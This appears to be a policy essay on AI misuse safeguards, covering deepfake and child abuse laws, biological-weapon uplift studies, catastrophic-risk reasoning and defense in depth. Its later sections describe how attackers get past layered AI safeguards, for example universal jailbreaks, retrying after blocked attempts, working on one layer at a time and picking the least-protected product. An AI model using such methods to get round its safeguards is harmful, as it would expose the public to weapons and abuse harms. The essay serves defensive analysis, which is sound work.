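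Her argument is convincing for an app that only makes sexual deepfakes. Society loses nothing of value when the app disappears, so the quality of its safeguards doesn't matter. The argument doesn't extend to a general image editor, which millions of people use for other things. A law that banned every tool capable of producing a sexual deepfake would amount to a zero-failure requirement, because one successful deepfake would prove that the tool was illegal. A ban on tools intended for that purpose doesn't have this effect. The EU avoided the problem by giving general systems their own test, and Arkansas also included a reasonable-safeguards clause in Act 827.

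The US Take It Down Act applies after someone has made an image and posted it. A platform that receives a valid request must remove the image within 48 hours and make reasonable efforts to find identical copies. Platforms have had to comply since May 2026, and the Federal Trade Commission can take action against those that fail to "reasonably comply". Of all these rules, the deadline comes closest to requiring zero failures, because removal after 49 hours is late however good the platform's record is. Legislators can require this more easily than a safeguard that never fails, because a platform controls whether it removes a reported image, while a safeguard's success also depends on what users try next.

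The deadline applies only to images that someone reports. Shultz, Heumann and colleagues (2026), in *Targeted and Ignored*, note that the UK now has a 48-hour rule as well, while the EU sets no fixed deadline. But they would rather measure success by prevention than by takedowns. They searched 200 websites for the names of all 720 members of the European Parliament and found 50, including one in six of the women, depicted in or associated with deepfake pornography. That count is broad, since only eight members, all women, appeared in manipulated sexual images that were still online.

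Another 22 appeared on what Shultz and colleagues call gateway sites, which show a politician's portrait or biography next to a link to a nudification tool. Shultz and colleagues want the ban to cover these sites and the misuse of open-weight models. A gateway site might otherwise escape the ban, because its owner advertises somebody else's tool and may not have made any images.

### Child sexual abuse material

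Child sexual abuse material is the hardest case for anyone who accepts that safeguards will sometimes fail. The EU ban is broader for material depicting children than for material depicting adults. It applies regardless of consent and covers wholly synthetic material, so the child need not be a real, identifiable person. In many countries, possessing a single image is a crime.

The European Union applies the same safeguard test to sexual images of children as to sexual deepfakes of adults. The provider of a general image model must have reasonable and adequate measures, and one abusive image does not by itself put it in breach. The test may still require stricter measures against sexual images of children. No lawful customer wants them, so the main drawback of a stricter filter is that it also blocks some innocent requests, such as those for a parent's beach photograph or a medical illustration.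 It is reasonable to accept more of these false positives to prevent sexual images of children.

Even this prohibition has exceptions for people who work against the abuse. Police may handle the material in an investigation, and, where national law gives them a defense, testers may check whether a model will produce it. Without that defense, a developer could not lawfully measure how often its own safeguard fails. A ban with no exceptions would therefore make it harder to show that a model met a zero-failure requirement.

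Authorities and companies enforce the prohibition through detection, reporting and removal, and each of these misses cases. Much detection software compares a file's digital fingerprint with those of images analysts have already identified, so it misses newly generated pictures. Other programs try to recognize new material but make more mistakes. Researchers found the abuse material in LAION-5B only after 21 months. US law requires online services to report the material they become aware of to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, but not to search for it. Removing an image from one website does not remove copies people have saved.

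Kamachee and colleagues recount that reports to the center involving generative AI rose from 4,700 in 2023 to 67,000 in 2024. These figures include related offenses, such as using AI to write guides to grooming children. The IWF found 3,440 realistic AI-made videos of child sexual abuse in 2025, up from 13 the year before. Both increases are alarming, but they may partly reflect more searching, and both counts omit undetected cases. Arrests are also an incomplete measure. In early 2025, police made dozens of arrests in connection with an online community for AI-made abuse material that had hundreds of members.

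If a zero-failure requirement applied to this work, each of the 67,000 reports would count as proof of failure, and a company that never looked for the material would appear to have a perfect record. Detection teams need a standard that credits them for finding more.

The prohibition still matters even though enforcement is incomplete. No company may treat some number of abuse images as its allowance for the year. Once someone finds an image, it must be removed, and the person who made it is liable even if the total number of images has fallen by 90%. Zero tolerance toward each image is compatible with judging the controls by how much they reduce harm.

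### Biological weapons

Governments have banned biological weapons just as absolutely. The countries that joined the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 promised "never in any circumstances" to develop, produce or stockpile them. The treaty has no inspection system, and the Soviet Union ran a large secret weapons program for years after ratifying it. National laws apply the ban to individuals, and in the United States a person who develops a biological weapon can go to prison for life.

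AI developers' duties are less absolute. The AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to "assess and mitigate" systemic risks, including help with such weapons. California's law lets the developer choose its safeguards. Neither law makes a developer liable merely because one dangerous answer got past a filter.

On paper, the EU is stricter about sexual deepfakes than about help with a pathogen. It requires image generators to "reliably prevent" the prohibited material, but requires developers to "mitigate" systemic risks. The maximum fine is 7% of turnover for the former and 3% for the latter. The contrast is smaller than these terms suggest, because "mitigate" can require a great deal when the risk is mass death, and the duty covers many risks that are harder to define than a nude picture. Still, these laws offer little support for the claim that safeguards against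 catastrophic misuse are already subject to a zero-failure requirement.

The bans therefore cannot explain why someone would accept 50 successes in 1,000 attempts to get past the deepfake safeguard but reject the same number for the pathogen safeguard, since any of the 100 successes may be part of a crime. The two cases differ in how many failures the standard allows. For sexual deepfakes, the EU permits some failures if the provider has taken reasonable and adequate measures and corrects the misuse it learns about. Someone who wants to permit none for pathogens needs an argument about how much harm a single success could do.

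## Catastrophic misuse: when one success decides the outcome

Fifty sexual deepfakes of different women harm 50 women. If 50 people each get real help with a dangerous pathogen, the likeliest result may be that nobody gets hurt, but one of them could kill thousands. People who want a stricter standard for catastrophic misuse start from this difference. Their argument has four premises and a conclusion:

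1. The harm from sexual deepfakes is roughly a sum of many separate harms.
2. Most of the harm from catastrophic misuse comes from a few very large events.
3. When many people try, even a low rate of leakage can leave a high chance that at least one of them succeeds.
4. Nobody can undo a catastrophe, and it may happen before anyone learns that the safeguards were failing.
5. Therefore, a percentage reduction in successful misuse does not show that safeguards against catastrophe are adequate.

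The conclusion falls short of a zero-failure requirement. Someone can accept it and still think that a small chance of failure is tolerable.

### Many small harms and a few large ones

The total harm from sexual deepfakes is only roughly the sum of the harm from each case, because one case can lead to others. The first fake nude at a school may give other pupils the idea, and women who see politicians targeted may decide not to run for office. But no single deepfake accounts for a noticeable share of the worldwide harm.

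People who work on biological risk often point to Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult, when discussing the most harmful kinds of misuse. In 1995 the cult released the nerve gas sarin on three commuter lines in Tokyo, killing 13 people and injuring thousands (The Irish Times, *Artificial intelligence*, 2026). Even this attack falls below the threshold of 100 deaths that xAI once used. A contagious pathogen could do far more damage with a release of the same size, because each infected person can infect others.

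When very large events are rare but still account for much of the total, statisticians call the distribution heavy-tailed. A simple version gives the chance that an event's harm X exceeds some level x:

$$P(X > x) = \left(\frac{x_0}{x}\right)^{\alpha}$$

Here x₀ is the smallest harm that counts, and α determines how quickly events become rarer as they get larger. The largest 1% of events cause 10% of the total harm if α is 2, and about 66% if α is 1.1. Nobody has enough cases of catastrophic misuse to estimate α for AI, so the claim that a few events would cause most of the harm has to rest on reasoning about how such attacks would work.

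The claim that one success decides the outcome is more plausible for contagious pathogens than for cyberattacks. Criminals already extort hospitals and businesses, and a model that made such attacks slightly easier could do most of its damage through many attacks rather than a single one. That harm would accumulate like the harm from sexual deepfakes, even if it came to billions of dollars. An attack that shut down a national power grid would fit the claim better.

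### The chance of at least one success

Suppose there are n attempts at catastrophic misuse, and each has the same chance p of ending in a catastrophe, regardless of how the others turn out. The chance that every attempt fails is (1 − p) multiplied by itself n times. The chance of at least one success is therefore

$$1 - (1 - p)^n \approx 1 - e^{-np}$$

The approximation is good when p is small. The product np is the expected number of successes.

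With 1,000 attempts and a 5% chance of success each, the expected number of successes is 50. A new safeguard that cuts the chance per attempt to 0.5% reduces the expected number to 5, but the chance of at least one success is still 99.3%. If the chance per attempt starts at 0.05% instead, the expected number is 0.5 and the chance of at least one success is 39%. A safeguard that cuts the chance per attempt by 90% then reduces the expected number to 0.05 and the chance of at least one success to about 5%. Both safeguards prevent 90% of expected successes, but a catastrophe is unlikely only after the second.

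Far fewer people want to cause mass death than want a nude picture of a classmate, so the number of attempts, n, may be small. If ten people a year try, and each has a 0.5% chance of success, the expected number of successes is 0.05 a year, and the chance of at least one is about 5% a year. Over ten years at the same rate, that chance is 39%. A low rate of attempts delays the problem but doesn't remove it, unless safeguards improve faster than attackers do.

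Real attempts are correlated. If someone publishes a universal jailbreak, many attempts may succeed together, and if nobody finds one, nearly all may fail. Suppose there is a 5% chance that such a jailbreak spreads and lets all 1,000 attempts through, and that otherwise none succeeds. The expected number of successes is again 50, but the chance of at least one is 5%, compared with almost 100% if attempts were independent. If a company reports only an average success rate of 5%, readers can't tell which case applies.

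The formula also applies to one person who keeps trying. Bengio and colleagues report that skilled attackers got past safeguards about half the time when they had ten tries. If the tries were independent, each would have had only about a 7% chance of success.

### Learning from the first failure

A provider can learn quickly that its image generator is making sexual deepfakes. X restricted Grok within weeks, but women whose images were already circulating may live with them for years, so the harm of a deepfake can also be irreversible. In a catastrophe, though, a larger share of the total harm has already happened by the time anyone can react.

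With a contagious pathogen, an outbreak could be the first clear sign that a safeguard failed. Earlier failed attacks don't always serve as a warning. Aum Shinrikyo sprayed anthrax from a building in Tokyo in 1993, with no known victims, and the authorities learned what it had done only after its sarin attack two years later.

The provider of a hosted model has a better chance of noticing attempts at catastrophic misuse, because it can look for them. In September 2026 Anthropic said it had blocked several attempts by people who may have wanted to use pathogens as weapons, according to enikos.gr's report of a *New York Times* analysis. Some suspicious requests seemed to come from state laboratories. Such monitoring weakens the premise that a catastrophe would come without warning, but the provider may fail to recognize some attempts.

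In *Irreversible and Catastrophic*, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2006) argues that time to learn is worth paying for. When a harm is irreversible and regulators don't know how large or likely it is, he wants them to buy an "option" to prevent it later, much as an investor pays for the right to decide later. A developer could do this by giving a new biology feature only to a few vetted laboratories at first. It would lose income from other customers, but it could still withdraw the feature if the laboratories found it more dangerous than expected. The option is worth the lost income only if the developer can expect to learn something during the delay.

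### Is a 90% cut worth the same everywhere?

One could accept these calculations and still object that safeguards should be judged by expected harm, not only by the chance of at least one success. If every success causes the same harm H, the expected harm is npH, so a 90% cut in expected successes always removes 90% of the expected harm. Cutting expected successes from 50 to 5 barely changes the chance of at least one catastrophe, but it prevents 100 times as many catastrophes on average as cutting them from 0.5 to 0.05. Judging safeguards only by that chance would mean rejecting a measure that saved many lives.

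The economist is right that a safeguard's value is the harm it removes, but whether it is adequate depends on the harm that remains. Five expected catastrophes are far too many for a responsible release, even if there would have been 50 without the safeguard. The developer should adopt the safeguard and still not release the model.

Expected value can also help decide whether the remaining harm is acceptable. If H is $1 trillion (100,000 deaths at $10 million each), then 0.05 expected successes leave an expected harm of $50 billion, and by this measure a release is worthwhile only if its benefits are greater. With 5 expected successes, the expected harm is $5 trillion. A developer who knows only that its safeguard prevents 90% of successes can't tell which case applies. So even by the economist's own method, a percentage reduction doesn't establish that a safeguard is adequate.

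The method assumes that every success adds the same harm, which is not true of some catastrophes. Once a virus has spread around the world, a second release of the same virus may add little harm. In the extreme case, the first success does all the damage, so the expected harm is H multiplied by the chance of at least one success.

| Cut in expected successes | Chance of at least one | Harm avoided if every success adds H | Harm avoided if only the first adds H |
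|---|---|---|---|
| From 50 to 5 | From almost 100% to 99.3% | 45 H | 0.007 H |
| From 0.5 to 0.05 | From 39% to 5% | 0.45 H | 0.34 H |

If only the first success matters, the cut from 50 to 5 is nearly worthless, because the catastrophe happens anyway. But with most attacks above the legal thresholds, later successes matter too. A fifth attack that kills 200 people is as bad for its victims as the first was for theirs, so preventing it is just as valuable. Some attacks would combine both kinds of harm. A person quoted in The Irish Times' headline fears that one mistake would destroy the public's remaining trust in science. That loss would come mostly with the first attack, while later attacks would still add deaths.

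### An answered request is not yet an attack

In these calculations, p is the chance that an attempt ends in catastrophe. Tests of safeguards usually measure how often a model answers a dangerous request. But a person who gets an answer still has to judge whether it is right, obtain materials without alerting anyone, set up a laboratory, make the procedure work, produce enough of the agent, release it effectively and avoid arrest in the meantime.

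Let ℓ be the chance that the safeguard lets an attempt through, and s the chance that the person then completes all the remaining steps. Then

$$p = \ell s$$

A safeguard that blocks 95% of attempts lets 50 people through in 1,000 attempts. If each of them has a 1 in 100 chance (s) of going on to cause a catastrophe, the expected number of catastrophes is 0.5 and the chance of at least one is 39%. If s is 1 in 10,000, the chance of at least one is 0.5%. The same number of people get through in both cases, so anyone who uses that number to argue for a stricter standard also needs evidence about s. Some of these people might also have succeeded without the model, so the risk it adds depends on how much it raises their chance of success.

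The best public evidence about novices comes from a randomized trial by Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, and randomly assigned them to two groups. Both groups could use the internet, and one could also use the leading large language models (LLMs) from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the usual safety classifiers. Participants worked alone in a real laboratory for eight weeks in the summer of 2025, four hours a day, five days a week. Their five tasks, which used a harmless virus, together modeled how a scientist builds a virus from its genetic sequence.

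The main measure was whether a participant completed the three core tasks: growing cells, assembling pieces of DNA and producing the virus. Four of the 77 people with LLMs did so (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%), a difference that could easily be due to chance. The LLM group's clearest advantage was in cell culture, where 69% succeeded compared with 55% of the other group, though this difference fell just short of statistical significance. The LLM group was also ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked.

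So few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a real effect. Hong and colleagues calculated that it had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. When they pooled the data from all five tasks after the fact, they estimated that LLMs made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The plausible range was 0.74 to 2.62, and a value below 1 would mean the models made success less likely. The trial is evidence against a tenfold uplift from the models of 2025, but not against a twofold one.

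The trial also tested only some of the steps an attacker would have to complete. Hong and colleagues supplied the laboratory and materials, and participants did not have to combine the tasks into one project. A real attacker would face those extra difficulties, but he could also work for longer than eight weeks, study at home and recruit friends, which the trial ruled out. Five people completed the core tasks using only the internet, which suggests that inexperience alone doesn't stop everyone.

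In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 30 biosecurity experts, 17 virologists and 30 superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions) to predict the result. It surprised most of them. Their median forecast was that 27% of the LLM group would complete the core tasks. The researchers also asked for the chance of a human-caused disease outbreak in 2028 with at least 100,000 deaths or $1 trillion in damage. After the forecasters learned the result, their median estimate of that risk fell from 0.3% to 0.2%.

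If a repeat of the trial found that LLMs raised the success rate from 5% to 25%, the median forecaster would put the chance of an outbreak at 0.7%. A fivefold increase in the success rate would roughly double the risk, which makes sense if the other steps remain difficult and some of the risk doesn't come from novices. The forecasts included accidental leaks from laboratories, so they are not estimates of misuse alone. But they illustrate why a small probability is little reassurance, since a 0.2% chance of 100,000 deaths is an expected loss of 200 lives in a single year.

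### Stronger models and more skilled users

Developers have released much stronger models since the trial. But already in 2025, OpenAI's o3, one of the models available to participants, outperformed 94% of virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties, according to METR (2026), an organization that evaluates AI models. Hong and colleagues' participants still rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. This fits a common view that laboratory work depends on tacit knowledge, skills that people learn by doing and find hard to put into words.

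Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) give another explanation for part of the result in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* They and other researchers at SecureBio and RAND reread the participants' conversations and laboratory notebooks for the DNA assembly task. Of the 60 people in the LLM group who requested materials for it, only 29 ended up using a combination of DNA pieces and a method that could have worked, and 12 of those 29 (41%) succeeded. Choosing the pieces and method is done on a computer and takes no manual skill, but the models often gave wrong advice about it. Rodriguez and colleagues report that the models of 2026 no longer make several of those mistakes.

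The 41% probably overstates how well novices in general would do with better advice, because those who got the early choices right may also have been more able. The reanalysis still gives a good reason not to apply the trial's result to current models. Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026) go further in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, arguing that the simplest route to biological misuse requires only basic laboratory skills. They draw on about 60 years of combined laboratory experience, which deserves some weight but doesn't replace another trial. In November 2026, Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* described laboratory trials of more capable models as still at an early stage. For its own model, Beam, Reflection had run only a small trial in which novices wrote plans.

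Anthropic's tests suggest that models now help skilled people more. The company labels help with known chemical and biological weapons CB-1 and help with novel ones CB-2. In June 2026 it judged that Claude Mythos 5 had reached CB-1 but not CB-2. It called the CB-2 judgment much less clear than for earlier models, and thought that without safeguards the model could significantly help "well-resourced threat actors". In September, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the next version concluded that the new model could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon, but that it did not replace rare expert talent.

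Those judgments relied on few people. MCNAIR, which reviewed the public evidence for the September decision, noted that the tests may have involved fewer than ten experts and that only three gave feedback on chemical weapons. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) also lists an August update to the threshold for novel weapons, so the June and September decisions may not have used the same threshold.

In November Anthropic tested Claude Mythos 5.2 with expert teams, and the blogger thezvi quotes the results in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*. Graders estimated that the teams would have needed 15 working days to produce their reports without the model. The equivalent estimate for Claude Opus 5.5 in the same exercise was 8.4 days. Saving experts two or three weeks is real uplift, but it doesn't give them a working weapon. No report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and the model often misjudged which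 technical details mattered.

Skilled attackers are fewer than novices, so n is lower, but each has a much better chance of completing the remaining steps. Ten people with a 1 in 100 chance add as much expected harm as 1,000 people with a 1 in 10,000 chance. A trial that finds little average uplift among undergraduates provides almost no evidence about uplift for those ten. Drew Endy, a synthetic biologist at Stanford, considers the effect of today's chatbots on biological risk relatively limited, according to enikos.gr, and worries more about models trained directly on genetic data. Jason Hausenloy of the Center for AI Safety told The Irish Times that a large bioweapon incident could happen within a year, which few of Parry and colleagues' forecasters would have called likely.

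### How much extra caution?

Because the probabilities are so disputed, some writers argue that society should take more precautions against catastrophes than an ordinary cost-benefit analysis would justify. Sunstein has argued for extra caution, but *Beyond the Precautionary Principle* (Sunstein, 2003) rejects a strong version of it, which requires anyone who creates a potential risk to prove that their activity is safe. Every course of action, including doing nothing, carries some risk, so the principle would forbid all of them. A filter that blocks every question about dangerous viruses may also delay a vaccine. Dawn Bloxwich, whose team investigates suspicious activity on Google DeepMind's models, told The Irish Times that the information used to create a bioweapon is also used to create an antidote.

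In *The Catastrophic Harm Precautionary Principle*, Sunstein (2006) defended a narrower principle, that it makes sense to take precautions against the worst case when a catastrophe is possible. He gave three reasons. People sometimes fail to appreciate the expected value of enormous losses. Politicians delay because precautions cost money now and the benefits come much later. And sometimes nobody can assign a probability to the harm, which economists call uncertainty rather than risk.

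Underestimated losses and political delay are reasons to apply expected value properly rather than abandon it. A regulator who already gave 100,000 deaths their full weight and acted in time would not need extra caution on those grounds. Uncertainty in the economists' sense, when probabilities are unknown, is a reason to use another method. A regulator might then choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad. But Sunstein's earlier objection applies to that method too, because the worst outcome of withholding a model might be a natural pandemic without a vaccine. Regulators also aren't completely ignorant of the probability of catastrophic misuse. The middle half of Parry and colleagues' forecasts before the trial ranged from 0.005% to 1%, a 200-fold range that still excludes most higher probabilities.

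*In Harm's Way* (2005), a review of Sunstein's work in *America*, accused him of inconsistency for supporting both nuclear power and extra precautions against catastrophe. He could reply that nuclear power also replaces coal, which kills people through air pollution. It is harder to answer the review's point about justice, that those who profit from imposing pollution on others bear responsibility for the risks. By the same reasoning, a developer can't justify a risk of mass death merely by showing that its customers gain more than strangers can expect to lose.

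In *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, the economist Martin Weitzman (2009) explained how ignorance can produce a heavy tail. If losses follow a bell curve with a known spread, losses many times larger than usual are practically impossible. But if researchers have to estimate the spread from a few cases, they must allow for a much wider one, and averaging over the possible spreads makes extreme losses more likely. More data reduces this effect but doesn't eliminate it. In what he called the dismal theorem, Weitzman concluded that under some conditions the expected loss of welfare has no finite value, so standard cost-benefit analysis breaks down.

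Nordhaus, another climate economist, stressed that the theorem requires both heavy tails and strong aversion to risk. The infinite loss is also hard to take literally for misuse, because an attack can't kill more people than there are on Earth. But Weitzman's reasoning is still useful when the loss is finite. Suppose a regulator gives equal credence to a forecaster who puts the yearly risk at 0.005% and one who puts it at 1%. The average is about 0.5%, nearly all of it due to the pessimist. The regulator should therefore plan for a risk about half the pessimist's figure and 100 times the optimist's.

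In *The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)*, Taleb, Read and colleagues (2014) would forbid any action that might severely harm the public worldwide unless its proponents show with near-certainty that it is safe. They avoid some of Sunstein's criticism by limiting the rule to "ruin", the total failure of a system. A gambler can make up for a bad night later, unless they lose everything and can't play again. The formula for at least one success applies here too, with n as the number of times a society takes the risk. A 1% chance of ruin each time becomes a 63% chance over 100 times.

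It is hard to decide which cases this rule should cover. Taleb and colleagues applied it to genetically modified crops, which farmers had by then grown for almost two decades without a global disaster. Most catastrophic misuse would not be ruin. An attack that kills 200 people or costs $2 billion is terrible, but society recovers and can improve its safeguards afterward. An engineered pandemic comes much closer to ruin. But even then, a developer who withheld a model could not show with near-certainty that the world was safer without it, because the same model might help stop a natural pandemic. For both kinds of attack, it is more reasonable to limit the probability that an attack succeeds despite the safeguards, and to lower that limit as the possible harm grows.

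## Defense in depth: what several imperfect layers achieve together

Developers try to keep that probability low through defense in depth, which means combining safeguards so that one may catch what another misses. A request to a hosted model might have to get past a filter on what the user types, then the model's refusal training, then a filter on the answer. Each layer will sometimes fail, and how much misuse they stop together depends heavily on whether they fail on the same requests.

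### Reactors, aircraft and Swiss cheese

The phrase "defense in depth" comes from military planning, and nuclear engineers turned it into a method. In *Defence in Depth in Nuclear Safety* (1996), the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) lists four barriers between the radioactive material in a typical water-cooled reactor and the outside world: the fuel itself, the cladding around it, the sealed cooling circuit and the containment system. Five levels of defense protect these barriers. Staff first try to prevent faults, then to control those that occur, and then rely on safety systems to stop an accident from damaging the core. If that fails, they try to limit the damage, and at the last level emergency services protect people outside the plant. The IAEA adds that having several levels doesn't justify running a plant when one is missing.

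Aircraft designers similarly give an airliner more than one engine and more than one hydraulic system, so the pilots can still land if one fails.

The best-known image of defense in depth comes from James Reason, a psychologist at the University of Manchester. He compared each barrier to a slice of Swiss cheese, whose holes are the barrier's weaknesses. A hazard causes harm only when the holes in all the slices line up. Some holes are active failures, such as a nurse misreading a label, and others are latent, such as a bad design decision that nobody notices for years.

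In their November 2025 update, Bengio and colleagues applied Reason's Swiss cheese model to AI. Their layers are training, deployment, monitoring after release and society's ability to withstand harm. The next full edition, *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), compares layering safeguards to controlling an infectious disease with vaccines, masks and hand-washing, none of which works every time.

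### Multiplying the misses

Suppose each of three layers misses 10% of attempts, and the misses are independent, meaning that an attempt that gets past one layer is no more likely than any other to get past the next. The share that gets past all three is

$$0.1 \times 0.1 \times 0.1 = 0.001$$

or 0.1%. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), a US advocacy group, does the same calculation for five such layers in *Securing AI Through Defense in Depth* (2025) and gets 0.001%, noting that this assumes independence.

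Now suppose the three layers also share a weakness, which 2% of attempts exploit. All of those attempts get through, and the other 98% face the layers as before:

$$0.02 + 0.98 \times 0.001 \approx 0.021$$

Leakage is now about 2.1%, or 21 times as high, and about 95% of it comes from the shared weakness. Such a weakness could arise if a company trained all three layers on the same examples of dangerous requests, because a type of request missing from those examples might get past every layer.

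The company could easily overlook the problem if it tested the layers one at a time. Each would miss 11.8% of attempts, which is not much worse than 10%. Multiplying the three miss rates would give an estimated leakage of 0.16%, but the true figure is about 13 times as high. The company has to test all the layers together to measure it.

### Why engineers discount redundancy

Engineers call it a common-cause failure when one event or flaw disables several safeguards at once. In 1989 the tail engine of a United Airlines DC-10 broke apart over Iowa. The three hydraulic systems that moved the flight controls all ran through the tail, and engine fragments cut all of them. The crash landing killed 112 of the 296 people on board. At the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant in Japan in 2011, an earthquake cut off grid power, and a tsunami then flooded nearly all the backup generators.

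The NRC, the US nuclear regulator, warns that common-cause failures can be a major reason highly redundant systems fail. One of its examples is the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. Someone had left valves shut on the backup water lines, so none of the three backup pumps could get water to the steam generators for the first eight minutes.

Engineers allow for this by assuming that some fraction of failures will affect every copy of a component. Suppose a pump fails one time in 100. Three independent pumps would fail together one time in a million. But if 5% of pump failures have a cause that disables all three, they fail together about one time in 2,000. A fourth pump would barely change that figure. *Common Cause Failures Dominate and Defeat Redundancy*, a paper in NASA's archive, states that no amount of redundancy can bring the total probability of failure below the probability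 of a common-cause failure.

The usual remedies are separation and diversity. Designers put backup systems in different fire zones so that one fire can't destroy them all, and they use different kinds of equipment so that one manufacturing fault can't affect every unit. The problem returns when designers make systems share parts to save money or space. IAEA's *Application of the Principle of Defence in Depth in Nuclear Safety* (2024) warns that small reactors built side by side may share a control room, and that a single external hazard could hit several of them. A safety analysis that considers only one reactor failing would then underestimate the risk.

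The IAEA also points out that when layers are independent, each needs only moderate reliability, so engineers can learn its failure rate from experience. A few hundred tests can measure a 10% failure rate fairly well, but they would probably produce no failures if the rate were one in a million. AI safeguards lose this advantage if nobody has checked that their layers are independent.

### Accidents and adversaries

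Reason developed his model for accidents. According to *The Swiss cheese model of safety incidents*, an article on patient safety, the holes open and close at random, and the model emphasizes randomness rather than deliberate action. People who misuse AI act deliberately and can try again after a failure. Even if each attempt has only a 0.1% chance of getting through, someone who makes 1,000 independent attempts has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once.

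People attempting misuse can also learn from their failures. A lock with three dials of ten digits has 1,000 combinations, but if each dial clicks when it reaches the right digit, a thief needs to try at most 30 positions. Similarly, suppose each of three layers of safeguards misses 10% of attempts. A user who has to get past all three at once by luck needs 1,000 tries on average. If he can tell which layer stopped him and work on one at a time, he needs about 30, assuming that whatever worked on the first layer still works when he reaches the next. A provider can make this harder by giving the same refusal whichever layer acted.

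It can also penalize failed attempts. Suppose each blocked attempt has a 5% chance of getting the user's account suspended. Someone who needs 30 attempts then has about a one in five chance of completing them before losing the account, and someone who needs 1,000 has almost no chance. But the suspension hardly matters if the user can open a new account in a minute.

An adversary can also choose the least-defended route, whereas a flood is no more likely to strike a plant because its backup generators are badly placed. If a company puts five layers on its chatbot and only one on another product that uses the same model, the adversary will choose the other product. The average protection across the two products is therefore a poor guide to his chances.

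### Who gives up and who is only delayed

The same set of safeguards can work very differently on different people. Suppose casual users who want to make a sexual deepfake meet three obstacles: the app store has removed the obvious apps, the chatbot on their phone refuses, and the website they find next demands payment. If half of them give up at each obstacle, 125 out of 1,000 will go on to make the image, so the obstacles will have prevented 87.5% of the abuse without being hard to overcome.

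Suppose a skilled and patient person faces three obstacles to getting a weapon, and each takes him two weeks to get past. Together they delay him by six weeks but don't stop him. Safeguards don't stop the skilled and patient makers of sexual deepfakes either, such as the experienced members of MrDeepFakes. But those makers account for only part of the total harm from sexual deepfakes, while the few people who would persist in seeking a weapon may account for most of the expected harm from catastrophic misuse.

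Bengio and colleagues similarly write in the 2026 edition that removing a model from a platform is a significant barrier to many casual users but not to motivated ones.

Delay can still be valuable if someone uses the time. At a nuclear site, a fence that takes an intruder ten minutes to cut through is useful if guards arrive in five, and nearly useless if they arrive in an hour. *The application of Defence in Depth in nuclear security* argues that a site's fences and other physical barriers are not independent layers, because they all serve to detect or delay an intruder and need an accompanying response. Six weeks of delay could therefore prevent an attack if a provider spots the suspicious account in two weeks and the police act within another three. If nobody reviews what the attacker is doing, as is usual when people run their own copies of an open-weight model, the attack just happens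 later.

### What is known about layered AI safeguards

In the 2025 update, Bengio and colleagues concluded that combining safeguards at different stages strengthens protection against misuse. They also said that how well current measures work overall remains uncertain, partly because researchers lack shared ways to measure it. In tests, several layers have sometimes failed together when an attack was designed to defeat each of them.

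The 2026 edition is a little more positive about the layers. Bengio and colleagues report progress in building systems with several effective layers and rate filters on requests and answers as very effective at reducing accidental harm and misuse. But they say progress against the worst cases is slow and attackers still succeed at a high rate.

The earlier figure of about half within ten tries comes from developers' reports on one type of attack. It doesn't measure how often someone gets past every layer of a company's protection against dangerous biology, where companies concentrate their strongest safeguards. Leakage there could be much lower. The evidence supports using several layers, but it doesn't support multiplying their failure rates to estimate leakage.

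### Making the layers less alike

The choice of the next layer matters more than the number of layers. The table starts from the three layers that share a weakness and compares some possible improvements.

| Change | Leakage |
|---|---|
| None | 2.1% |
| Add a fourth filter that misses 10% and has the same weakness | 2.0% |
| Repair half of the shared weakness | 1.1% |
| Add an independent barrier that misses half of what reaches it | 1.0% |

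Adding a mediocre barrier that fails for different reasons than the existing filter does far more good than adding another good filter that fails for the same reasons. *Towards Safe World Models* (2026), a survey of AI systems that predict how their surroundings will change, recommends that safeguards rely on partly independent observations, models and authority, so that one faulty component can't defeat them all.

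Delayed review of usage can reveal misuse that a filter would miss. A filter has to allow or block a request within moments, usually based on a single request or conversation, while reviewers can look back over a month of activity and notice that a series of harmless-looking questions adds up to a dangerous project. When someone discovers a new jailbreak, the provider can search old records for it. Users also get no immediate sign of what the reviewers noticed, which makes it harder for them to learn from failed attempts. But the answers have already gone out by the time anyone reviews them, so delayed review can help against a weapons project that takes months but does little for the victim of a deepfake that took ten seconds to make and that her classmates saw the same afternoon.

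Identity checks strengthen the other layers by making it harder for a suspended user to return under another name and keep trying. However, they require honest users to give up some privacy, and people can get around them with borrowed or stolen identities.

Organizations outside the company add protection because they make their own decisions. A company's own layers may all fail because of one bad decision, such as a manager relaxing the rules to keep customers, but a payment processor or an app store can still refuse to deal with a nudification service. These organizations also have commercial interests, and the disguised apps that AI Forensics found show that a store can fail too.

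For biological weapons, one of the most important outside barriers is the screening of DNA orders. Laboratories often buy DNA made to order. A manufacturer that screens orders compares each requested sequence with known dangerous ones and checks who the customer is. A jailbreak doesn't change what the customer has to order, so it can't defeat this check as it can a filter. In the earlier formula p = ℓs, filters lower ℓ, while DNA screening lowers s, the chance of completing the remaining steps. The two layers aren't fully independent, because a model that answers dangerous questions might also advise its user on later obstacles. Screening also protects little if some manufacturers don't do it.

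Other barriers act even later. Bengio and colleagues list early detection of outbreaks and stockpiles of vaccines and medical equipment, which resemble the emergency plans around a nuclear plant. Against cyberattacks, a hospital can divide its network so that an intruder doesn't reach all of it, and keep backups offline. These measures work whether or not the attacker used AI. But there is little concrete evidence of how well they work against AI-assisted attacks, so nobody can confidently assign DNA screening any failure rate, including the 50% in the table.

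### Raising the cost of an attack

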